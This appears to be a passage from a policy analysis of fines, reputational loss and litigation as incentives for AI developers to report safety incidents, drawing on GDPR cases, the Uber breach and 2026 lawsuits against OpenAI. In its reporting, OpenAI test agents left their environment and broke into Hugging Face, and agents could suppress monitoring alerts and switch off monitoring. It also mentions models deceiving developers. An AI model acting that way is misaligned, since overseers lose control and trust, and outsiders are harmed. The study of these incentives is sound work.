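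According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Today's Twitter decision exposes a dismal view* (2020), the law would have allowed a $60 million fine against Twitter. The Irish regulator first proposed a fine of between $150,000 and $300,000, while the German regulator wanted between €7.3 million and €22 million. The board of national regulators ordered an increase but didn't set a figure. Regulators applying the same law to the same facts therefore disagreed by a factor of more than 50, which supports the complaint that high maximums make fines hard to predict.

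Booking.com learned in January 2019 that criminals had obtained the data of 4,109 hotel guests, including the credit card details of 283. It reported the breach 22 days late, and the Dutch regulator fined it €475,000 in December 2020 (European Data Protection Board's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach*).

Meta has paid more. On January 31, 2019, it found that it had stored users' passwords in readable form, but it didn't tell the Irish regulator until March 21, about 46 days late. The regulator fined it €8 million for the late notice, €8 million for failing to document two breaches and €75 million for poor security (Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*). A second decision three months later concerned an attack on 29 million Facebook accounts, which Meta had reported without all the required information. The regulator fined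 it €251 million in total, including €8 million for the incomplete report and €3 million for poor records (Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*).

Ireland's public health service, the HSE, received the smallest of these fines in August 2026. Intruders had entered abandoned hospitals where the HSE kept patients' paper records, and the HSE twice failed to notify the regulator in time (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

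| Organization and decision | Failure | Fine for notification | Legal maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, December 2020 | 2 days late, poor records | €450,000 | About $60 million | 0.8% |
| Booking.com, December 2020 | 22 days late | €475,000 | At least €10 million | Under 5% |
| Meta, September 2024 | 46 days late | €8 million | At least €600 million | At most 1.3% |
| Meta, December 2024 | Incomplete report | €8 million | At least €600 million | At most 1.3% |
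| HSE, August 2026 | Two late or missing reports | €30,000 | €1 million, the Irish limit for public bodies | 3% |

The maximum fine for Meta is a lower bound, calculated from another of its fines. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) lists a €1.2 billion fine on Meta from May 2023. That fine could not exceed 4 percent of turnover, so Meta's turnover was at least €30 billion, and 2 percent of that is €600 million. Its actual turnover was far higher, so the true share of the maximum is well below 1.3 percent. The same is true of Booking.com, which had billions in sales.

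High maximums don't lead to high fines by themselves. The fines on Twitter and Booking.com would both have fitted under California's $1 million cap. Meta's would not, and the revenue-based maximum let the regulator fine Meta, the largest company, about 18 times as much as Twitter. The Twitter and Booking.com fines weren't unusually low for the GDPR. Booking.com's ranks 254th of 3,059 recorded fines, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Booking.com B.V*, so more than nine in ten were no larger. The average fine in the CMS count is about €2.3 million, but the two largest, on Meta and TikTok, make up 28 percent of the total, and both were for processing data without a proper legal basis.

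If the Commission fined AI developers at 0.8 percent of the maximum, as in Twitter's case, a firm with $47 billion in turnover would pay about $12 million for a missed report, one with $10 billion about $2.5 million, and one with $500 million about $125,000. With a one-in-ten chance of sanction, a $12 million fine makes reporting the cheaper choice only if disclosure costs the firm less than about $1.3 million. That threshold is twelve times the one under California's full cap, but less than a hundredth of the one under the full 3 percent fine.

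These cases are a limited guide because all of the organizations eventually reported themselves, and a regulator might punish a company much more severely for hiding a breach until somebody else exposed it. The Irish regulator also decided four of the five cases. The fines came late, too. Meta reported the passwords in March 2019 and learned the size of its fine five and a half years later. A company that discounts future losses at 10 percent a year would value an €8 million fine that far off at under €5 million.

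The Irish regulator also counted violations conservatively, imposing one fine for Meta's two documentation failures and one for the HSE's two notification failures. The GDPR caps the total fine for linked processing at the maximum for the most serious infringement, so a European regulator can't turn a small offense into a huge fine by counting it many times.

### When silence costs no more than a worse offense

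Marginal deterrence means penalties rise with the seriousness of the offense, so a person already breaking the law still has a reason not to do something worse. If robbery and murder carry the same sentence, the sentence gives a robber no reason to spare a witness.

California's law sets the same $1 million cap for a report filed a day late, a report that conceals a death, a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk and a release without the safeguards that the developer's own framework promised. Suppose a developer could save $200,000 by not reporting a near miss, or make $16 million in profit by releasing a model four weeks early without those safeguards. With a one-in-three chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine for either violation is about $333,000. That is more than the developer would save by not reporting, so it would file the report. But it would still come out more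 than $15 million ahead by skipping the safeguards.

Judges and regulators can restore some of the difference between minor and serious offenses by fining the minor ones well below the maximum. The Irish regulator did this with Meta, whose fine for the late report was about a tenth of its fine for poor security. The AI Act would let the Commission do the same, because its 3 percent maximum covers both a missed report and a failure to reduce systemic risk, and is high enough to allow very different fines for the two. A $1 million cap allows much less difference. If a Californian court kept the full $1 million for the worst safety violation and followed the same proportions as in Meta's case, the fine for a missed report would be about $107,000. With a one-in-ten chance of sanction, that fine would make reporting worthwhile only for incidents that cost less than about $12,000 to disclose.

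Grading fines by harm can weaken the incentive to report. Suppose a company knows that its security was poor and expects a €75 million fine if the regulator learns of a breach. If it reports the breach, it will certainly be fined. If it stays silent and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, it risks the €75 million fine plus €8 million for failing to report, for an average of €8.3 million. The fine for silence would have to be more than €675 million, nine times the fine for the breach, to make reporting cheaper. A schedule that treats silence as a paperwork offense therefore rewards companies for hiding their worst failures, even if it looks fair. At the same odds, California would need a separate cap of $9 million on fines for silence to offset its $1 million fine for breaking a framework.

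## Reputational damage and lawsuits as penalties

A company that doesn't report an AI incident risks more than a fine. Customers may leave, investors may pay less for its shares, and governments may sue under laws that don't mention incident reports. If these losses are large enough, the company has reason to report even where the fine is tiny.

But much of the damage comes from the incident itself, and the chance of avoiding that part gives the company a reason to hide the incident. Suppose a developer's model breaks into a hospital's network. When customers learn of the break-in, they take away business worth $50 million in profit. If they also learn that the developer hid it for a year, they take away another $30 million. Only the $30 million is concealment loss, because the developer would lose the $50 million even if it reported the break-in. Getting caught would cost the developer $81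 million, including California's full $1 million fine. If the chance of sanction is one in three, silence costs $27 million on average and reporting costs $50 million, so the developer stays silent.

Suppose customers grow angrier about break-ins, so the $50 million loss doubles, but no angrier about hiding them. Reporting then costs the developer $100 million and silence costs about $44 million, so silence saves more than before. Most research on corporate reputation measures the loss from an incident together with the loss from hiding it, which makes it easy to overstate how much reputation encourages reporting.

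### Measuring lost reputation from share prices

Economists usually estimate reputational loss from a company's share price on the days when bad news breaks. They calculate how much value the company lost beyond the movement of the whole market, then subtract fines and compensation. If a company worth $10 billion falls 3 percent further than the market, it loses an extra $300 million in value. If it owes $50 million in fines and compensation, the estimated reputational loss is $250 million. This represents the future profit that investors expect the company to lose as customers, suppliers and lenders demand better terms.

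The biggest losses in this research follow false accounts. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 firms against which US federal authorities opened cases for misstated finances from 1978 to 2002. The firms lost 38 percent of their market value on average when the news came out. Karpoff and colleagues divided that fall into three parts:

- About a quarter was a correction, as investors learned what the firm was really worth.
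- About 9 percent reflected fines and lawsuits that investors expected.
- The remaining two thirds was lost reputation.

Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per firm, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large.

This comes unusually close to measuring concealment loss. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, which resembles the cost of the truth coming out, and another $3.08, which resembles the cost of having lied. On those figures, lying costs more on average than telling the truth once the chance of exposure passes about 25 percent. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about a third of frauds come to light, which would put most firms above that threshold, though they treat a third as an upper limit. Hundreds of firms lied anyway. Their managers may have underestimated the risk, or expected to leave before the losses came.

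The sample contains only firms that authorities caught and chose to pursue, so it probably overrepresents the worst lies. The people deceived were the investors who set the share price, whereas a hidden AI incident may deceive neither the company's shareholders nor its customers.

### Customers and strangers

Reputational damage depends heavily on whether the victims do business with the company. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied this in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, using British enforcement announcements. Until early 2011, the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. British investors almost never sue over such announcements, so the share price reacted to a single piece of news with a known penalty.

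The researchers started from 341 enforcement announcements. After they removed individuals, unlisted companies and cases where news had leaked or other events made the effect hard to isolate, 40 remained. Reputational losses in the whole group were about nine times the fines. But in the 26 cases where the misconduct harmed customers or investors, such as selling people unsuitable mortgage policies, the firms' reputational losses were 2.31 percent of their market value. In the 14 cases where it harmed third parties, the shares rose by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. Fines in the third-party cases were larger on average as a share of firm value, so leniency by the regulator doesn't explain the difference.

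In half of those 14 cases, the firm had failed to file required reports about share transactions with the regulator. HSBC and UBS, for instance, each paid £100,000 for this in 2005. An AI developer that fails to file an incident report has committed a similar offense, which suggests that investors may not react much to the missing report itself. Six of the 26 customer and investor cases also involved reporting, but those firms had been late in telling their own shareholders something they needed to know.

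With only 14 third-party cases, a true loss of around 1 percent of market value would be hard to distinguish from no loss. But research on pollution, with a much larger sample, supports the same conclusion. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms lost market value when news of a violation broke, but that the loss was about as large as the legal penalties. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first report of an allegation cut share prices by 1.69 percent on average, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. The loss beyond the legal penalties, which would reflect reputational damage, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*,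 repeated the analysis, confirmed the result and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data either.

When a steel company pollutes a river, it harms the people downstream, but its customers learn nothing about the quality of its steel. The British study's researchers concluded in a VoxEU column that the market won't punish wrongs against third parties, so regulators should penalize them much more heavily than wrongs against customers and investors.

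### Cyberattacks that companies hid

Only one of these studies compared companies that disclosed an event with companies that hid the same kind of event. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied cyberattacks on listed US companies from 2010 to 2015 and described the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018). A company's shares fell 0.72 percent on average over the following month when it disclosed an attack promptly, and 3.56 percent when it kept quiet and somebody else found out.

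Amir, Levi and Livne read the 2.84-point gap mainly as evidence that companies hide their worst attacks. Two other measures support this reading. The undisclosed attacks were more severe both by the companies' own damage estimates and by an index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. If the hidden attacks had instead been no worse than the disclosed ones, the whole gap would be a loss from concealment, about four times the cost of disclosure, and reporting would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 20 percent.

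How much more severe decides how much concealment loss is left.

| If hidden attacks were this much worse than disclosed ones | Fall expected had the company disclosed | Left over as concealment loss | Chance of discovery above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.72% | 2.84% | 20% |
| Twice as bad | 1.44% | 2.12% | 40% |
| Three times as bad | 2.16% | 1.40% | 61% |
| Five times as bad | 3.60% | None | Reporting is never cheaper |

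The average doesn't show which row is right. Among companies that had withheld news of an attack for at least two weeks, the researchers found a larger fall of 4.83 percent. This could mean that investors punish long delays or that companies delay longest when the news is worst.

They also estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is a 40 percent chance that one has happened. By then the share price already reflects some of the bad news, so admitting the attack lowers the price less. After a summer in which several laboratories admitted losing control of models, investors in AI companies may already assume that such incidents happen, and one more admission may do little damage.

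| Event | Cases | Fall in market value | Part due to lost reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts (Karpoff and colleagues) | 585 | 38% | About 25% of market value |
| Misconduct harming customers or investors (Armour and colleagues) | 26 | 2.62% | 2.31% of market value |
| Misconduct harming third parties (Armour and colleagues) | 14 | None measurable | None measurable |
| Environmental violation, first allegation (Mirova) | 478 | 1.69% | None measurable |
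| Cyberattack the company disclosed (CLS Blue Sky Blog) | About 300 in all | 0.72% in a month | Not separated |
| Cyberattack the company hid (CLS Blue Sky Blog) | Included above | 3.56% in a month | Not separated |

### Which pattern fits AI developers

Most victims of the AI incidents that became public in 2026 were strangers to the developer. Hugging Face was another AI company, and the German website and the Australian government had not bought the models that got into their systems. Under the three state laws, the typical reportable event is a mass-casualty attack or a billion dollars of property damage, and most of the people hurt would have no contract with the company that trained the model. This looks like the pattern for pollution, where legal penalties provide nearly all the deterrence. That is a problem for the state laws, whose legal penalty for failing to report is only $1 million.

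OpenAI seems to understand the distinction. According to Xinhua, it said the July incident had not affected customer data, product functionality or service availability, which is what a company would want its customers to know.

However, customers arguably have good reason to care when an AI agent harms someone else. A business that lets an agent into its email and files has to worry about what the agent will do there, and an agent that attacks a stranger could attack its owner. Customers could therefore learn something about the product from news of the Hugging Face break-in, unlike news of a chemical spill. How much they learn depends on the incident. OpenAI's experimental models were running a hacking test with their filters off, so a customer using the released version could reasonably think the episode had little to do with its own risk. If a released model had quietly copied a law firm's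 documents, other law firms using it would have cared.

| Hidden incident | Who is harmed | Closest evidence | Reputational loss in that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model copies a customer's private files | Customers | British cases involving customers or investors | 2.31% of market value |
| A test model breaks into a stranger's website | Third parties | British third-party cases, pollution | None measurable |
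| A share prospectus leaves out a serious incident | Investors | False accounts | About 25% of market value |
| A model deceives its developer inside the laboratory | Nobody yet | No close match | Unknown |

The percentages can't simply be multiplied by an AI company's value. At OpenAI's $1.25 trillion, the average fall for a disclosed cyberattack would be $9 billion, which is hard to believe for an ordinary breach, and Armour and colleagues found that larger firms lost a smaller share of their value. But even a hundredth of that fall would be $90 million. If investors react to an incident at all, the loss in value is so much larger than the fine that the fine barely affects the decision to report. Deterrence then depends on how much more value the company would lose for hiding the incident.

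All of these studies used companies whose shares trade daily. OpenAI is private, so its value changes only when it sells shares or when employees and investors sell theirs, and it can choose the timing. A scandal that breaks between funding rounds may have faded by the next one. Amir, Levi and Livne also found that companies hid more attacks when fewer analysts followed them and when their governance was weak, and few analysts follow private companies. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, so its share price can fall within minutes of bad news, which raises the cost of both disclosing an incident and having hidden one. Alphabet and Meta have traded for years, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so the effect of an AI incident on their share prices could be lost among other influences.

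### Growth after the July disclosures

Neither OpenAI's sales growth nor the demand for Anthropic's shares suggests that customers or investors turned against the companies after the July 2026 disclosures, though both might have been stronger without the incidents.

OpenAI's funding round is equally ambiguous. The valuation was 11 percent below the company's first target, which could reflect the break-in, the training pauses, the coming lawsuits or general worry about AI shares that autumn. Companies also often ask for more than they get. According to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times, AI venture capital in California totaled $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of that money was probably committed before the Hugging Face attack became public.

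If customers really don't mind incidents, disclosure costs a company little, and a small fine is enough to secure it. But customers who don't mind a break-in may not mind a cover-up either. The evidence from the summer concerns incidents that companies admitted, some of them late, so it bears on the cost of disclosure and hardly at all on concealment loss. The nearest thing to a test of concealment loss began on November 16, when California accused OpenAI of disclosing only 27 of more than 80 incidents. The market's response to that accusation is not yet clear.

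### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint leaves room for 100 more defendants whom the state hasn't identified. No state had previously sued over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

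The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and letting its agents into other people's systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta argues on the nuisance claim that unsafe tests put companies, public bodies and people online at more risk than the tests' value to society can justify.

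The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so each violation would cost the two named defendants $5,000 combined if a court held both liable. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations.

| What a court might count | Violations | Penalty if both defendants are liable |
|---|---|---|
| Each incident OpenAI allegedly kept from the public | At least 53 | $265,000 |
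| Each alleged loss of control | At least 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each of a million customers misled by a safety claim (invented figure) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly and to surrender any profits from the alleged violations (disgorgement). Disgorgement may recover little because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter. The state would probably have to argue for something narrower, such as the money OpenAI saved by testing in an environment with weak isolation.

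The court orders could cost more than the payments. Bonta has asked the court to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance and make OpenAI test and develop its models safely. If complying delayed a release by four weeks, the lost profit would be about $10 million by the lower of the earlier estimates, which is ten times the maximum penalty for a missed report. A court could also order changes that last for years.

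Most of this liability would exist even if OpenAI had reported everything on time. A state that thinks the testing was dangerous can sue over it no matter who reveals it. Bonta drew on OpenAI's own publications, citing its October admission that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise (Associated Press). In the reporting condition, the exposure over unsafe testing is a cost of disclosure and favors silence, while the claim about misleading the public is closer to a concealment loss. None of the requested remedies sets a separate penalty for the 53 or more incidents that OpenAI allegedly didn't publicize.

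OpenAI answered that it takes misalignment (its word for models acting against their instructions or goals) seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General's office on industry-wide standards. It could also point to the framework for disclosing such incidents that it published on September 16, when it promised to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Mint reports, citing Reuters. By then, two months after the attack and two weeks before the state's subpoena, Bonta's investigation was already in the news.

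No court had ruled on either claim when the coverage appeared in mid-November. California also has some reason not to push too hard, because AI funding helped turn the state's budget from a multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times. That hasn't stopped the Attorney General, but the regulator of a less profitable industry wouldn't have the same reason to hold back.

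### Other governments

The July disclosure brought in other states within weeks. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter does a company little harm by itself, but it makes later concealment much riskier, because an employee who deletes a log after the company receives it may be destroying evidence.

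At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging that it hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them. These cases concern harm to users, the kind that customers punish most. Florida's lawsuit, announced in the state attorney general's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The case is therefore partly about hiding a product's dangers, and it threatens an individual as well as the company.

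British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closest to penalizing a failure to report. The Canadian province sued over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP. None of the three state AI laws would treat the shooter's messages as a critical safety incident. But if a court accepts that a report would have prevented deaths, the damages would be for the failure to report, and no $1 million cap would apply.

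Liability of that kind could deter companies where reputational damage doesn't. Suppose reporting a worrying user costs a company $50,000 in staff time and privacy complaints. If nobody intervenes, there is a 1 percent chance that the user will kill people, and then a 50 percent chance that a court will award $100 million. Staying silent would cost the company $500,000 on average, ten times the cost of reporting. Liability wouldn't provide this incentive for incidents that hurt nobody, or where a plaintiff can't prove that a report would have changed anything. A province can show that a shooting happened, but a plaintiff would struggle to show what a state emergency office would have done with one more report about a deceptive model.

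### What hiding a breach cost Uber

Uber's settlement over a 2016 data breach gives a firmer idea of what concealment can cost. Late that year, two hackers stole personal data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers, including the license numbers of some 600,000 American drivers. Uber's security team paid the hackers $100,000, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and told neither the people affected nor the authorities. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became chief executive in 2017, made the breach public that November. In September 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

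The settlement covered poor security as well as the missing notices, and nobody outside the negotiations knows how much of it was for each. The loss from concealment, not counting customers who left, was $148 million if the whole settlement was for concealment and $74 million if half of it was.

Uber's payment averaged $2.9 million for each of the 51 governments, slightly less than New York and Illinois can charge for a repeat violation of their AI incident laws. The total was large because nearly every American state had a law requiring companies to notify people of stolen data, and Uber had broken so many of them at once. Only three states have AI incident laws, and at Uber's average they would collect $8.7 million in total.

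| Cost of disclosing the incident | Odds needed if the whole $148 million was for hiding | Odds needed if half was | Odds needed at three states' average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 6% | 12% | 53% |
| $50 million | 25% | 40% | 85% |
| $100 million | 40% | 57% | 92% |

If disclosing an incident would cost a developer $10 million, a penalty the size of Uber's would make the developer report it even at fairly low odds of being penalized. The penalty would still be too small to make a developer report that a model had deceived it inside the laboratory, because the earlier guess for the odds of a penalty in that case was 1 in 24. If only three states collected, the developer would have to think a penalty more likely than not before the $10 million disclosure became cheaper than staying silent.

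Uber's concealed breach came out because the company changed its leadership, not because outsiders discovered it. The new chief executive had less to lose from the old breach than the people who had hidden it. AI laboratories often lose and replace staff, so a manager who hides an incident depends on the silence of people who may soon work elsewhere.

In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation. Sullivan had hidden the new breach from the Commission, which was already investigating Uber's security because of an earlier one. The charges depended on that investigation and on the hackers' crime, so an executive who hides a model's deception from an unsuspecting government would not necessarily face the same ones.

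## Whether harsher penalties lead firms to report less

At most plausible odds of sanction, California's $1 million cap is too low to make a developer report an incident that would be expensive to disclose. Raising the cap looks like the obvious answer. But some economists and lawyers think harsher penalties can produce *defensive non-reporting*, in which a company avoids filing reports, or avoids learning facts that would oblige it to file one, because it fears the legal consequences. Their argument has five steps:

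1. The developer is usually the first to know about an incident, and sometimes nobody else ever does.
2. Investigators and plaintiffs can use what the developer knows and writes down against it.
3. A harsher penalty therefore makes that knowledge more expensive to have.
4. The developer can escape the expense without filing an honest report. It can look less, call fewer events incidents, or file so many reports that officials can't read them all.
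5. Beyond some point, raising the penalty leaves the state knowing less.

Step 3 is true of some penalties and false of others.

### What each penalty does to the decision

A penalty for the incident itself adds to the cost of disclosing it, unlike a penalty for silence. The table shows the effect of adding $1 million to each kind of fine, assuming a one-in-three chance of sanction.

| Extra $1 million on the fine for | Added cost of reporting on time | Added cost of reporting late | Added expected cost of silence |
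|---|---|---|---|
| Never reporting | None | None | $333,000 |
| The incident itself | $1 million | $1 million | $333,000 |
| Reporting late | None | $1 million | None |

Suppose disclosure costs $3 million, the fine for silence is $7 million, and a hidden incident has a one-in-three chance of being discovered, in which case the developer bears both costs. Silence costs about $3.3 million on average, so the developer reports. If the state adds a $1 million fine for the incident itself, reporting costs $4 million and silence about $3.7 million, so the developer hides it. Raising the fine for silence above $8 million makes reporting cheaper again. Beyond that point, each extra dollar in the fine for the incident requires two extra dollars in the fine for silence.

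The objection therefore holds for penalties on incidents but mostly fails for penalties on not reporting them. State law mixes the two, since California's cap covers breaches of a developer's safety framework as well as missed reports. Suppose a report would reveal such a breach and certainly bring the full fine. Raising the cap by $1 million then adds $1 million to the cost of reporting but only $667,000 to the expected cost of staying silent. A higher cap discourages this developer from reporting unless its chance of being sanctioned if it stays silent is above one half.

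Fines for honest mistakes have a similar effect. A report due within 72 hours will often contain errors. Suppose disclosure costs $200,000, the fine is $1 million and the chance of sanction for silence is one in four. Silence costs $300,000, so the developer reports. Now add a 15 percent chance that a court will later find an honest report incomplete and impose the full fine. Reporting costs $350,000, and the developer says nothing. If *e* is the chance that an honest report draws the fine *F*, and there is no concealment loss, the developer reports when

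*F(p − e) ≥ D(1 − p)*

So a larger fine helps only if the authorities punish failure to report more often than honest error. With a $3 million fine, this developer would report after all. If *e* were 30 percent, no fine would be large enough to make it report.

The state laws excuse a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. A developer could use that exception to defend a wrong risk estimate in a report. But the exception is part of the ban on misleading statements, and it doesn't clearly excuse a report that is four days late or omits something engineers found the following week.

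In *Truth or Consequences* (1999), John Livernois and C. J. McKenna modeled factories that report their own pollution and showed that a lower fine for violations can bring more truthful reports and more compliance, because the regulator can order a factory that admits a violation to clean up. For example, suppose cleaning up costs $20,000, the fine for polluting is $50,000, the extra fine for lying is $100,000 and the chance of being caught is one in four. Admitting the violation costs $70,000 and lying costs $42,500 on average, so factories lie, and only a quarter of the polluters end up cleaning up. If the regulator drops the $50,000 fine, admitting costs $20,000 and lying costs $30,000 on average, so all the polluters admit the violation and clean up.

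Their result requires that the regulator can make a firm that confesses fix the problem, and that some penalty for lying remains. The state AI laws are weak on the first condition, since an incident report doesn't by itself require a developer to change anything. Forgiving violations also gives firms less reason to avoid them.

### Companies that stop looking

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) examines companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. A company that monitors its staff prevents some crimes, but it also helps prosecutors discover the ones that still happen, and the company is fined for those. A higher fine increases both the savings from preventing crimes and the expected cost of having the remaining ones discovered. If the second increase is larger, the company monitors less.

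Suppose a developer expects ten incidents a year, each costing it $1 million in penalties if the authorities learn of it. Without monitoring, the authorities learn of one in ten, for an expected cost of $1 million a year. Monitoring prevents two of the ten incidents, but its logs raise the chance of exposure for the rest to three in ten, so the expected cost rises to $2.4 million. The developer would refuse to monitor even if monitoring were free. Tripling the penalty would increase the added expected cost of monitoring from $1.4 million to $4.2 million.

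If monitoring prevented eight of the ten incidents, the expected cost would fall to $600,000, and tripling the penalty would make monitoring more attractive. Because monitoring triples the chance of exposure in this example, it has to prevent more than two thirds of incidents to lower the expected cost. Nobody has published a figure for the share of incidents that monitoring AI agents prevents. A system that can halt an agent partway through a break-in should prevent far more harm than one that only keeps records.

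Arlen's model concerns liability for the wrongdoing itself, but a fine for not reporting can also give developers a reason to avoid finding incidents, because the state deadlines start only once the developer has noticed something. For example, an incident might cost $10 million to disclose and have a one in ten chance of coming out, whether or not the developer knows about it.

| Fine for silence | Cost if the developer never looks | Cost if it looks and finds the incident | Price of knowing |
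|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $1.1 million (it hides the incident) | $100,000 |
| $20 million | $1 million | $3 million (it hides the incident) | $2 million |
| $90 million or more | $1 million | $10 million (it reports) | $9 million |

However large the fine, learning of an incident costs a developer at most $9 million, because a developer that reports never pays the fine. But a fine large enough to make a developer report also gives it a strong reason not to look for incidents. This is the best version of the objection, since it applies to penalties for failing to report as well as penalties for incidents.

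The solution is to penalize firms for inadequate monitoring. To cancel a $9 million advantage from monitoring poorly, the fine would have to be $90 million if regulators caught one case in ten, but only $10 million if they caught nine in ten. Catching nine in ten is more realistic for inadequate monitoring than for hidden incidents, because an inspector can check whether a monitoring system exists and works without knowing what it missed. Illinois's annual audits could do some of this checking from 2028. Regulators could also treat a company as knowing about an incident from when it should have known, as Ireland's regulator did in Twitter's case.

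Developers also have commercial reasons to monitor their models, since engineers can't fix an agent without seeing what it did. Fear of fines seems a poor explanation for what OpenAI missed in the Hugging Face case. The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. He blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he is right, OpenAI's monitoring failed because the company was in a hurry, and a penalty for poor monitoring would have helped.

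### Lawyers and the written record

A company that has already found something odd can still influence how the discovery is documented. The best evidence comes from American companies that suffered cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. Companies often let an outside law firm run the investigation of a breach, because courts protect communications made to obtain legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and material prepared for a lawsuit (work-product immunity). Lawyers who hire the technical investigators can sometimes keep the findings from plaintiffs.

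About half of the 23 breach lawyers in the study routinely told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of his cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups." Lawyers were more willing to have a report written when the breached company's security had been good, so written reports are scarcer for companies whose security was poor.

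Legal exposure seems to have caused part of this. Several lawyers said they had changed their practice after courts refused to protect investigators' reports on breaches at Capital One, a bank, and Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores. One estimated that about three quarters of his cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and at least three quarters produced none afterward. Law firms still give similar advice. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* says recent federal rulings have made it harder to protect breach documents, and Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* warns that sharing findings widely, including with regulators, undermines the protection.

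Lawyers cooperated more with some regulators than with others. One law firm never released documents and offered to answer questions orally instead. Another lawyer always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission, because his client had to deal with it on other matters. Many thought the Federal Trade Commission's requests weren't worth complying with, because they believed the agency either had too few staff to bring a case or would punish the company severely however well it cooperated.

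Schwarcz and colleagues say that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. They chose people who specialize in breaches and didn't interview companies' in-house lawyers. The lawyers they interviewed were mainly trying to protect clients from plaintiffs. The interviews therefore show that companies put less in writing when the documents could cost them more in court, but they provide little evidence about what a fine for failing to report would do.

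A fine for failing to report could still encourage firms to avoid putting investigations in writing. Suppose disclosing an incident costs $1 million. The state has a one in three chance of proving a reporting failure if the firm has a written investigation, and a one in eight chance if nothing is in writing.

| Fine for silence | Expected cost of silence with a written record | Expected cost of silence without one | Cheapest course |
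|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $667,000 | $250,000 | Write nothing, stay silent |
| $3 million | $1.3 million | $500,000 | Write nothing, stay silent |
| $7 million | $2.7 million | $1 million | Report |

New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation would be enough to make the developer report this incident if it kept proper records. But the developer can lower its odds of being caught by keeping none, and then $3 million is too little. A $7 million fine, more than twice the current one, would be enough in either case.

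Lawyers can also influence when a reporting deadline starts, especially in California, where it runs from the discovery of an incident. Even under the "reasonable belief" test in New York and Illinois, they can keep the engineer who saw the logs away from the person who decides what the company believes. Lawyers who handle data breaches already limit investigation calls to a small group and ask technical staff to leave once they have shared what they know.

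To reverse these habits, Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping incident response materials confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved, and in return requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Congress has already adopted part of this idea. Under a 2022 law, critical infrastructure operators don't waive privilege by reporting a cyber incident to the federal government. The state gives up little with such a clause, since it removes a reason not to report without reducing the penalty for failing to report.

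### Reporting everything

Harsh fines can also produce too many reports. Takáts (2006), *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models this using banks that must report transactions they suspect of being money laundering. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that prosecutors later prove was laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one. The bank can't be sure which transactions are criminal, and it can't convey on a short form how suspicious each one is. As the fine rises, the bank starts reporting transactions it has less reason to suspect. At the extreme, it reports all of them, and the reports no longer help the government choose which to investigate.

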